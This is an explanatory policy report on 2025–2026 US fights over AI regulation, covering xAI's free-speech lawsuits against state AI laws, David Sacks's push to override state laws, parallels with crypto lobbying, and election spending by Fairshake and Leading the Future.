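In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, xAI argued that building a model is a series of expressive choices. Developers choose the training data, write or approve example answers for the model to imitate, and give it standing instructions about tone and politics. The complaint gives the example of a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. On this view, a developer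 resembles a newspaper editor or a video game designer, and a state that makes xAI retrain its chatbot Grok is changing xAI's message.

xAI also had an argument that does not require anyone to think of a chatbot as a speaker. Users have a right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted foreign political propaganda by post, although its authors abroad had no First Amendment rights of their own. By the same reasoning, Grok's users could object to a law that changes its answers even if Grok has no rights. This is the stronger argument for anyone worried about a government that tells chatbots what to say about politics.

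The speech argument is less convincing against a law about hiring and lending. A bank that turns down an applicant because of her race cannot defend itself by calling its refusal letter speech, and Colorado was regulating AI used in such decisions. Courts have also been cautious about the comparison with editors. When the Supreme Court protected social media companies' choices about their feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, asked whether there is any human expression to protect once a company leaves the choices to AI. In 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech in a suit against Character.AI by the mother of a boy who had killed himself.

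xAI's best point was about a single exemption. Colorado's law did not count it as discrimination if someone used AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow. A judge might well have agreed, but the point would be no use against a law that requires tests for biological or cyber risks, because such a law contains no comparable preference.

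The Justice Department moved to join the suit on 24 April, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). A December 2025 executive order had directed the department to challenge such laws. The department's announcement relied on the Constitution's equal protection guarantee and did not mention speech. However, the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that the department's complaint also challenged the law's disclosure requirements as compelled speech.

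No judge ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate approved an agreement, which both sides had asked for, that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, would not enforce the law until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request for an injunction. Legislators then replaced the law with SB 189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and mostly requires companies to tell people when AI has influenced an important decision about them. It takes effect in January 2027, and McDermott expected both xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it too. The lawsuit may have made legislators act sooner, but it probably wasn't the main reason they replaced the law. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and Weiser had called it "really problematic" eight months before xAI sued.

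xAI's third suit, against Minnesota, concerned a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. A company can owe $500,000 for each violation. xAI argued that the ban was too broad and singled out speech by its content. A judge refused to suspend it on 4 September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, points out that the law imposes strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable without having known or intended anything wrong, and that the appeal may settle whether the First Amendment allows this for AI companies. The answer would matter for AI safety, since some proposed laws would make developers pay for disasters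 whether or not they were careless.

A speech challenge did succeed in Montana that month. A political committee had used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers, and three of the candidates filed complaints under the state's deepfake law. The judge found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint and was broader than necessary to protect elections, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The order protects only the plaintiffs, the committee and its treasurer. They had used software to make a political point, so the judge did not have to consider whether a model's output is speech when no person is using it to express a view.

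### Are safety disclosures compelled speech?

This claim is the most dangerous one for existing AI safety laws. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and reports, so the claims about weights or outputs could invalidate little of it. If requiring companies to publish these documents violates the First Amendment, little of the law would remain.

The test case is xAI's suit against California's AB 2013. According to the research group LawAI, the law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its general sources, approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, claiming that it compelled speech, was too vague and destroyed the value of trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training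 Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law "modest on its face" but thought the suit worth following for the arguments it previewed. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling based on vagueness or trade secrets would threaten other AI laws less than one based on compelled speech.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the judges examine the law. xAI wants them to apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive and that Montana's right-to-compute law borrows. California wants the lenient test that courts have applied since a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertising. Under that test, a state may require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The trial judge, Jesus Bernal, used an intermediate test.

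There is a serious argument that safety disclosures do not qualify for the lenient test. In 2024 the appeals court now hearing xAI's case ruled against two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other required companies to assess how their services might harm children. The judges objected that the state was making businesses give opinions on contested subjects. A developer that reports on whether its model could help someone start an epidemic is also giving an opinion on a contested subject, since some experts consider that danger remote.

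Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it mostly requires developers to describe what they do. A company must say which tests it ran and what it found, and it may conclude that its model is safe. Developers must also report safety incidents to state officials, much as airlines report accidents and banks report suspicious payments to regulators. If courts applied strict scrutiny to every required statement of fact, the information that companies must publish when they sell shares would be at risk too. Transformer notes that a broad win for xAI could endanger nearly any disclosure law, which is a good reason to expect judges to avoid such a broad ruling.

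In Colorado, xAI added that the state did not need to demand such reports, since leading developers already publish similar ones and a state can test models itself. Voluntary reports are a poor substitute. xAI itself, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one only in August. To run its own tests, a state also needs enough access to the model, and a closed developer can refuse to give it.

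Bernal denied xAI an injunction on 4 March 2026, writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not a likelihood, according to MLex (2026). One reason was that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to the order as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that in May xAI asked the appeals court to reverse the decision, calling it "flawed from top to bottom". California answered in July that the summaries help people choose between products and are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

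Outside groups filed briefs in late July, while the appeal was pending. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, supported California. It argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few companies control what the public can learn about AI systems and that disclosure laws help people make informed choices "as both consumers and citizens". Another brief, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had almost 30 co-signatories. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the co-signatories, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

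xAI could lose and still make AI safety laws harder to enforce. If the appeals court upholds AB 2013 but adopts Bernal's intermediate test, companies will have a plausible case against each new disclosure rule, and judges may suspend some rules for months while they decide. Laws like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would all be open to such suits. With new frontier models arriving every few months, a long suspension could mean that several of them come out before anyone has to report on their risks.

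### Few lawyers in common

The lawyers xAI named in its suits against Colorado and California did not argue the main Tornado Cash cases. Kannon Shanmugam of Paul, Weiss argued the Texas users' appeal, Consovoy McCarthy represented Coin Center, and Waymaker and Hecker Fink defended Storm. In Colorado, xAI used the Denver firm Wheeler Trigg O'Donnell and its own staff lawyers. In California, it hired Clement & Murphy, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Clement & Murphy handles appeals for all kinds of businesses, so a crypto client would be weak evidence of a connection.

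The speech argument against AI laws seems to have come mostly from social media companies' fights with the states, and to have had little to do with crypto. Paul Clement, one of the firm's founders, argued *Moody v. NetChoice* at the Supreme Court for the internet companies' trade association, and xAI's main speech claim in Colorado draws heavily on that decision. The claim also cites cases about video games and a St Patrick's Day parade, but not *Bernstein*.

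EFF was involved in both of the older disputes. It backed Bernstein's suit, supported the users who challenged the Tornado Cash sanctions, and represented Green. The groups that Transformer names in its account of the California appeal supported the disclosure law, and Coin Center is not among them.

### "Woke AI" and government pressure

The argument was looser in Congress, where "censorship" meant officials' influence over what chatbots say. In December 2024 the House Judiciary Committee, under the Ohio Republican Jim Jordan, published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025 Jordan wrote to 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for their communications with that administration about restricting their models' output. He did not write to xAI, and he asked only about the period before Trump took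 office.

Four months later Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens accurate answers. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for its model's removal. The order's main example is an AI system that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures. xAI used the same example, naming Google's Gemini, to argue that developers' choices are expressive and that a state may not interfere with them.

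Opponents of government pressure on speech disagreed about the order. EFF called it a civil liberties threat, because companies that want federal contracts may change the models they sell to everyone. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, the group behind much of the right-to-compute campaign, defended it as light-touch, since companies could largely comply by disclosing how they had steered a model. That defence is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure duties are themselves censorship. xAI did not criticise the order in its Colorado complaint, but it quoted with approval a March 2026 White House statement that AI must not become "a vehicle for government to dictate right and wrong-think".

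The order is easier to defend in court than Colorado's law was, because a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys and no company has to sell to it. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make health charities adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. If an agency used a contract to dictate how a developer trains the models it sells to the public, the developer could rely on that decision, which xAI cites in its complaint against Colorado.

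## David Sacks and the attempts to override state AI laws

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former chief operating officer of PayPal, was the first White House "AI and crypto czar", a role he held for the first fourteen months of Donald Trump's second term. During that time, the crypto industry got a federal statute it had wanted for years. Sacks also wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but he failed to achieve this.

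### One adviser for two industries

Trump announced the appointment in December 2024. He wanted Sacks to help lead the crypto deregulation he had promised in his campaign, and to connect the White House with Congress and agencies such as the SEC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. He also told Sacks to protect free speech online, one of Sacks's favourite subjects. On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed executive orders on crypto and AI. The crypto order made Sacks chair of a working group on digital assets, and the AI order required him and two other officials to write a national AI plan. The group's report and the AI plan came out a week apart that July.

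Sacks worked for the government part-time and stayed at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. Federal officials may not work on matters that affect their own investments unless they sell those investments or get a waiver declaring their remaining interest too small to sway them. According to his first waiver, in March 2025, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. A second waiver that summer covered AI. In November 2025 the *New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and had no conflict of interest.

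The sales removed most of his direct stake in crypto. His AI holdings are harder to interpret, because nearly every software company now uses AI and few would ever train a frontier model. Still, an investor in several hundred startups has an obvious reason to prefer light regulation.

Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump named as senior AI adviser later in December 2024, came from a16z. He had spent much of his career managing products at companies such as Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, but his last big assignment at a16z was largely about crypto. In 2023 the firm chose him to run its first foreign office, in London, and "grow the crypto and startup ecosystem" there. Fortune (2023) reported that the firm planned university blockchain clubs and a school for crypto founders. a16z also invested $43 million in Gensyn, which was building a blockchain marketplace for computing power.

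Despite that background, Krishnan did not oppose all government oversight. In May 2026 he helped arrange for Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, so that officials could look for security risks before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that he would leave at the end of June and start a policy institution outside government.

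Sacks had left his own post in March 2026. As a special government employee he could work no more than 130 days in twelve months, and he said he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) also lists as members Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded Coinbase and the crypto investor Paradigm. Nearly all the first 13 members had run large technology companies, and hardly any were university scientists, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The council can only give advice, but Sacks remained one of the most prominent opponents of AI safety laws.

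### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in an essay. Sacks replied on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported.

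Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply stressing the company's work with the Trump administration and its preference for a national standard, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts smaller companies from its most demanding requirements. Anthropic also sells its models to tens of thousands of startups, so it would lose customers if regulation put them out of business. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who had worked with Sacks at PayPal, sided with Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

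Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. That is probably true, but it addresses only half of the accusation, because a company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it. The contents of the laws are better evidence, since a law that exempts most startups would do little to keep them out of the market. One company also could not have caused the "frenzy", because state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them on deepfakes, chatbots or hiring.

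The crypto industry had a similar quarrel in October 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, supported a Senate bill and published suggested industry standards. Other crypto entrepreneurs accused him of trying to use Congress against decentralised competitors. But Sacks did not need that example, because economists have written about regulatory capture since at least George Stigler's work in 1971, and a16z's founders had already applied the idea to AI.

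### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer's 2024 proposal for a pause in state AI regulation reached Congress within a year. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The text exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. States could still have prosecuted fraud committed with a chatbot, but they could not have enforced Colorado's AI law or a new version of SB 1047. The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

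Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But everything in a budget bill has to concern federal money, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition of funding. States would have had to refrain from regulating AI to get a share of $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure.

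Sacks supported the moratorium, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for it, according to the *Financial Times*. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors. Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so quickly.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the deciding figure. Her state had passed a law to stop AI companies from imitating musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and child safety groups feared that companies would use that wording to defeat the laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to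 remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once he knew it would lose, and many Republicans would presumably have accepted the compromise if Blackburn had stood by it. The moratorium still failed on its merits, because it would have taken away existing protections without replacing them with federal ones. Crypto played a small part. Thierer's doctrine predates the crypto fights, and the best-known corporate lobbyists for the moratorium were large technology companies.

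### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers often attach unrelated measures. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to include an override of state AI laws, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do it. The leaders never published an agreed text. State attorneys general objected again, and so did several prominent Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. The bill also needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats would not give up state laws for a federal standard that nobody had written. On 2 December Scalise said his party would look for another place for the measure.

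Nine days later Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Only the Constitution, Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it can override a state law, so Trump told several agencies to put pressure on the states. The attorney general had to create a task force to sue them, and its first target was Colorado. The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and could withhold some leftover broadband money from states with those laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices might override a state law that made a model alter truthful answers.

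Trump gave Sacks, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a part in most of these tasks. The order also required Sacks and Kratsios to propose a federal law that would spare state laws on children's safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. Those exceptions addressed some of the complaints that had defeated the moratorium, but they did not protect AI safety laws such as SB 53. The order's legal tools were slow and uncertain, and the threat to withhold federal money was weak against a rich state like California.

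### A framework, then a bipartisan draft

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, less than a week before Sacks left. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, arguing that development crosses state borders and affects national security. It also wanted to stop states from punishing developers for crimes that other people committed with their models. Under the framework, Congress would create no new AI regulator and would leave oversight to existing agencies and industry standards. On frontier models, the White House asked mainly that national security agencies have the expertise to understand them.

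The framework offered more than the moratorium, since it included protections for children and artists. It was still a bad trade for anyone worried about catastrophic risks, because states would lose the power to demand safety plans and the framework did not require developers to publish them.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed something closer to a real exchange. Their draft bill would override state AI laws for three years and make existing federal AI programmes permanent (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It also provides for audits, which SB 53 does not require. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group still objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

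The draft's time limit had advantages for both sides. States would get their powers back after three years unless Congress acted, which would give the AI industry a reason to negotiate a lasting law. But three years is a long time in AI, and a future Congress could renew the override. The bill had not become law by the midterm elections in November.

Republicans had meanwhile grown more divided over AI. In May, technology billionaires persuaded Trump to drop an AI executive order that much of his own movement would have welcomed, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). When the government restricted access to new models the following month, Sacks warned that it was undermining Trump's own strategy (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Axios, 2026). He consistently objected to controls on AI, whether they came from Democrats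 in California or from the administration he had served.

### Why crypto got its statute

Less than three weeks after the Senate removed the AI moratorium, Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. It regulates stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed price, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens, publish its reserves monthly and follow anti-money-laundering rules. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have priority over other creditors. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122, and many Democrats in both chambers voted for it.

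The crypto industry had just spent heavily on the 2024 elections, which helped, but the main difference is what each industry asked for. Stablecoin issuers wanted a federal licence that would persuade banks and customers to trust them, and they accepted duties in return. A Democrat could vote for the GENIUS Act as consumer protection, but the AI moratorium gave its Democratic critics no similar reason to support it. The GENIUS Act also left state regulators a role, since issuers with less than $10 billion of tokens can choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar to the federal ones. Few voters had strong views on stablecoins, whereas many parents worried about chatbots.

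The Clarity Act, the bill to settle which agency oversees the rest of the crypto market, tests this explanation. The same industry and the same president supported it. The House passed a version by 294 to 134 in July 2025, but the Senate declined to take it up in September 2026. Democrats and a handful of Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Critics thought the bill, by then over 600 pages long, would make lenient treatment permanent. Negotiations had also stalled over limits on officials' crypto businesses, a sensitive subject because Trump's family owned several.

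Supporters presented the Clarity Act as regulation too. "Whether you love crypto or you hate crypto, you should want it regulated," Ryan VanGrack, a vice chair of Coinbase, told NPR before the vote. Senator Cynthia Lummis said afterwards that Democrats had rejected safeguards for customers' money, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Too few senators believed the bill's safeguards outweighed its leniency. Crypto's money and allies had secured a bill that tightened some rules but could not rescue the Clarity Act, which opponents saw as an escape from rules, and by that standard the AI moratorium never had much chance.

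### Safe harbours and sandboxes

Lummis and Cruz also took up AI bills that resemble earlier crypto proposals. Both senators had been among the crypto industry's most active allies. Cruz, for example, sponsored the 2025 Senate resolution to repeal a tax-reporting rule for decentralised exchanges.

Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Under the bill, if a professional such as a doctor or lawyer relied on an AI system and made a mistake that harmed a client, the client could still sue the professional but generally not the developer. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's abilities, limits and instructions and keep it up to date. Developers who acted recklessly or deliberately did wrong would lose the protection. In January 2026 Lummis and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sponsored the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, an older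 House proposal under which programmers who never control users' money would not count as money transmitters. That bill addresses the charge on which a jury had convicted Roman Storm.

Both bills distinguish between the people who make a tool and the people who use it. This distinction is easier to defend for crypto software that nobody can alter after its release than for an AI model that a company runs on its own servers and can correct at any time. The RISE Act partly makes up for this by requiring disclosure, but a developer that wanted to keep its model secret could decline the bill's protection and face lawsuits as before. The bill has little to do with catastrophes, because it deals with situations such as a doctor advising a patient, where catastrophes rarely begin.

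Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from September 2025, is closer to a February 2020 proposal by Hester Peirce, a Republican SEC commissioner. Peirce wanted to exempt developers of new tokens from registration for three years if they published their code and plans, though fraud laws would still apply. Her reason was specific to crypto. A network may need to distribute tokens before it can run without a company behind it, but until it can, the law might treat those tokens as securities.

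Cruz's bill would let AI companies ask for relief from federal regulations that got in their way. They would have to explain the risks and how they would reduce them, and report any harm within 72 hours. A waiver would last two years, and companies could renew it for a total of ten. If an agency refused, the applicant could appeal to the White House science office, which would give the president's advisers the final decision. The bill would cover almost any federal rule, including those on medical devices or aircraft, whereas Peirce wanted to exempt developers from one set of rules to solve one problem. Financial regulators had run similar schemes, known as sandboxes, since Britain started one in 2016, so crypto is only one possible model for the bill.

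The SANDBOX Act would not affect state laws, because it covers only federal regulations. Neither bill passed in 2025, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless they pass before then.

### One national rule or many state laws

The best argument for a national rule is that developers sell the same frontier model in every state, so California's requirements affect customers in Texas who cannot vote for California's legislators. The federal government also has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that know most about biological and cyber threats. And if fifty states define "frontier model" or "safety incident" differently, companies will spend money on paperwork that doesn't improve safety.

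The crypto industry knew this problem well. Its companies needed money-transmitter licences in nearly every state where they did business, and in 2015 New York added a special licence for virtual currency. Several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers that summer because they thought the licence too costly. Small firms suffered most, and a16z says the same will happen in AI.

Frontier safety laws have created much less of a patchwork than state laws on other AI products. By late 2026 the main ones were in California, New York and Illinois, and their heaviest duties fell on a few companies with large legal departments. A startup that sells hiring software or a companion chatbot has more reason to complain, because states regulate those products in different ways. An override limited to such products might help startups without affecting AI safety laws. The 2025 moratorium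 would have removed both kinds of law.

Defenders of state laws also point out that Congress had argued for years about a national privacy law without passing one, partly because members disagreed about overriding the states. If Congress removed state AI laws first and promised federal rules later, the country could go without either for a long time. States can also try different approaches and copy what works. Congress seldom replaces a failed bill within a year, as California did when it followed the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53.

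Neither case rules out a federal law that sets duties at least as strong as SB 53's and overrides state laws only on the same subjects. Companies would get one set of rules on those subjects, and states could still regulate other matters. Anthropic and many critics of the moratorium have said they would prefer a good federal standard to state laws. The hard part is agreeing on what that standard would require. The Obernolte-Trahan draft was the first serious bipartisan attempt in this Congress to combine federal duties with an override of state laws.

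### The race with China

Sacks's main reason for overriding state laws was competition with China. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make Americans lose the AI race, Fortune (2026) reported. In July a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat the leading American systems on several benchmarks and ranked first on Frontend Code Arena, which compares models' ability to build web pages. Sacks called this "concerning" and used it to argue for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

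Crypto companies had made a related argument, that strict rules would drive business abroad, and Trump had promised to make America the "crypto capital of the planet". That worry had some basis, since an exchange can move its headquarters to a small island and keep serving foreign customers, as FTX did in the Bahamas. The fear about AI is that China will gain a military and economic advantage if American developers slow down, even if none of them moves. This is a more serious concern than losing a few exchanges, and it does not depend on what happened in the crypto fights.

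Kimi K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's argument. When it came out, no American law required developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and the state safety laws in force mostly required documents. Such laws can hardly explain why a Chinese laboratory had caught up on some tests. Sacks could answer that he was worried about future rules, and that even a short delay matters when the lead is small. That is a fair argument against a long approval process, but it gives little reason to oppose SB 53, which lets a developer release a model as soon as it has published its report.

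He also argued that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that China's rules on labelling data and marking AI-generated content were already stricter than America's. Since 2023 China has also required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. These checks mostly concern political content and may do little to prevent disasters. But they are closer to a licensing system than any American state's rules, and Chinese developers have advanced quickly despite them.

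Sacks further complicated his case by defending the sale of some advanced American chips to China. He reasoned that Chinese companies would otherwise build up a domestic rival. Amodei and others think access to chips limits Chinese developers more than anything else. If they are right, Washington could protect America's lead better through export controls than by cancelling state disclosure laws. Sacks might be right about the chips, but he was still willing to accept some Chinese progress for a longer-term aim, which is also what supporters of safety laws ask for.

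### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. They planned to introduce many bills on AI and data centers in January, when they would take control, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Overriding state AI laws without adding federal duties had already failed twice in Congress under Republican leaders, and after the election such a proposal had almost no prospect of passing.

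Trump could still veto any bill he disliked, and defeating a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that this could push both sides towards light federal rules on a few core concerns. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected different state laws to persist, though a federal standard is possible. A bargain would probably partly override state laws and impose real duties on developers. If the two sides cannot agree, the states keep their laws, so delay now helps supporters of state regulation.

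Anthropic had been trying to shape that bargain since before the election. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said the company had written and was circulating in Congress. The draft treated any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His warning was his best objection to any AI safety proposal, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold therefore catches smaller companies each year. Legislators can largely solve the problem by adding a revenue floor, as California did.

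On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei went well beyond disclosure and called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the laboratories. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs, and developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks again called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

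The accusation is stronger against this plan than it was against SB 53. If the government can stop a training run, the companies with the strongest models may keep their lead while a challenger waits for permission. Compulsory evaluators would also cost a new competitor proportionally more. But the waiting period would slow the leading developers most and give everyone else time to catch up. Kahn reported that in August, earlier in the quarrel, Amodei said Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. The waiting period fits that description, but the power to block training fits it only if officials use it evenly.

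Sacks had already offered an alternative in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that laboratories that wanted to go slower should do so voluntarily, and that product liability should discipline AI companies in place of an approval system. Liability avoids the queues and official discretion that he feared from a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences. It works less well when a disaster causes more damage than the developer can pay for. Product liability in the United States is also mostly state law. If Congress followed the framework that the White House published in Sacks's last week as czar, states could not penalise developers for what criminals did with their models, and a victim of an AI-assisted attack might have nobody solvent to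 sue.

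## From Fairshake to Leading the Future: election spending on AI

In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives set out to elect members of Congress who would vote for a federal law overriding state AI laws. Their super PAC network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules. It copied the method of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, and one of its two leaders was Fairshake's spokesman. Campaign filings name most of the donors, so the network's link to crypto is much better documented than crypto's link to the legal arguments against AI laws.

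### Fairshake's method

More than a dozen crypto firms set up Fairshake in 2023, according to NBC Miami. Its biggest donors have been Coinbase, Ripple and a16z. It has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, neither of which has "crypto" in its name. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. The watchdog group Public Citizen calculated that the crypto industry supplied 44% of all corporate money in those elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*.

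Fairshake keeps a large reserve and makes sure politicians know about it. On 28 January 2026 it announced that it had $193 million, one day before the Senate Agriculture Committee took up the Clarity Act, as FinTech Weekly pointed out. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly $75 million of that was new money. The deadline for campaign finance reports was three days later, which may explain the date, but senators on the committee almost certainly saw the figure. By October 2025 the industry was building a reserve of about $263 million, including money held by smaller committees. That was slightly more than the whole oil and gas industry had spent on the 2024 elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto’s Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025).

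Fairshake spends some of this money on a few expensive attacks that other politicians will notice. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Porter was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, one of crypto's harshest critics in the Senate, but had said little about the industry herself. Fairshake's ads called her a "liar" and a "bully" and falsely suggested that she had taken money from drug and oil companies. She finished a distant third in the primary. Adam Schiff, who came first, had far more money, so she might well have lost anyway.

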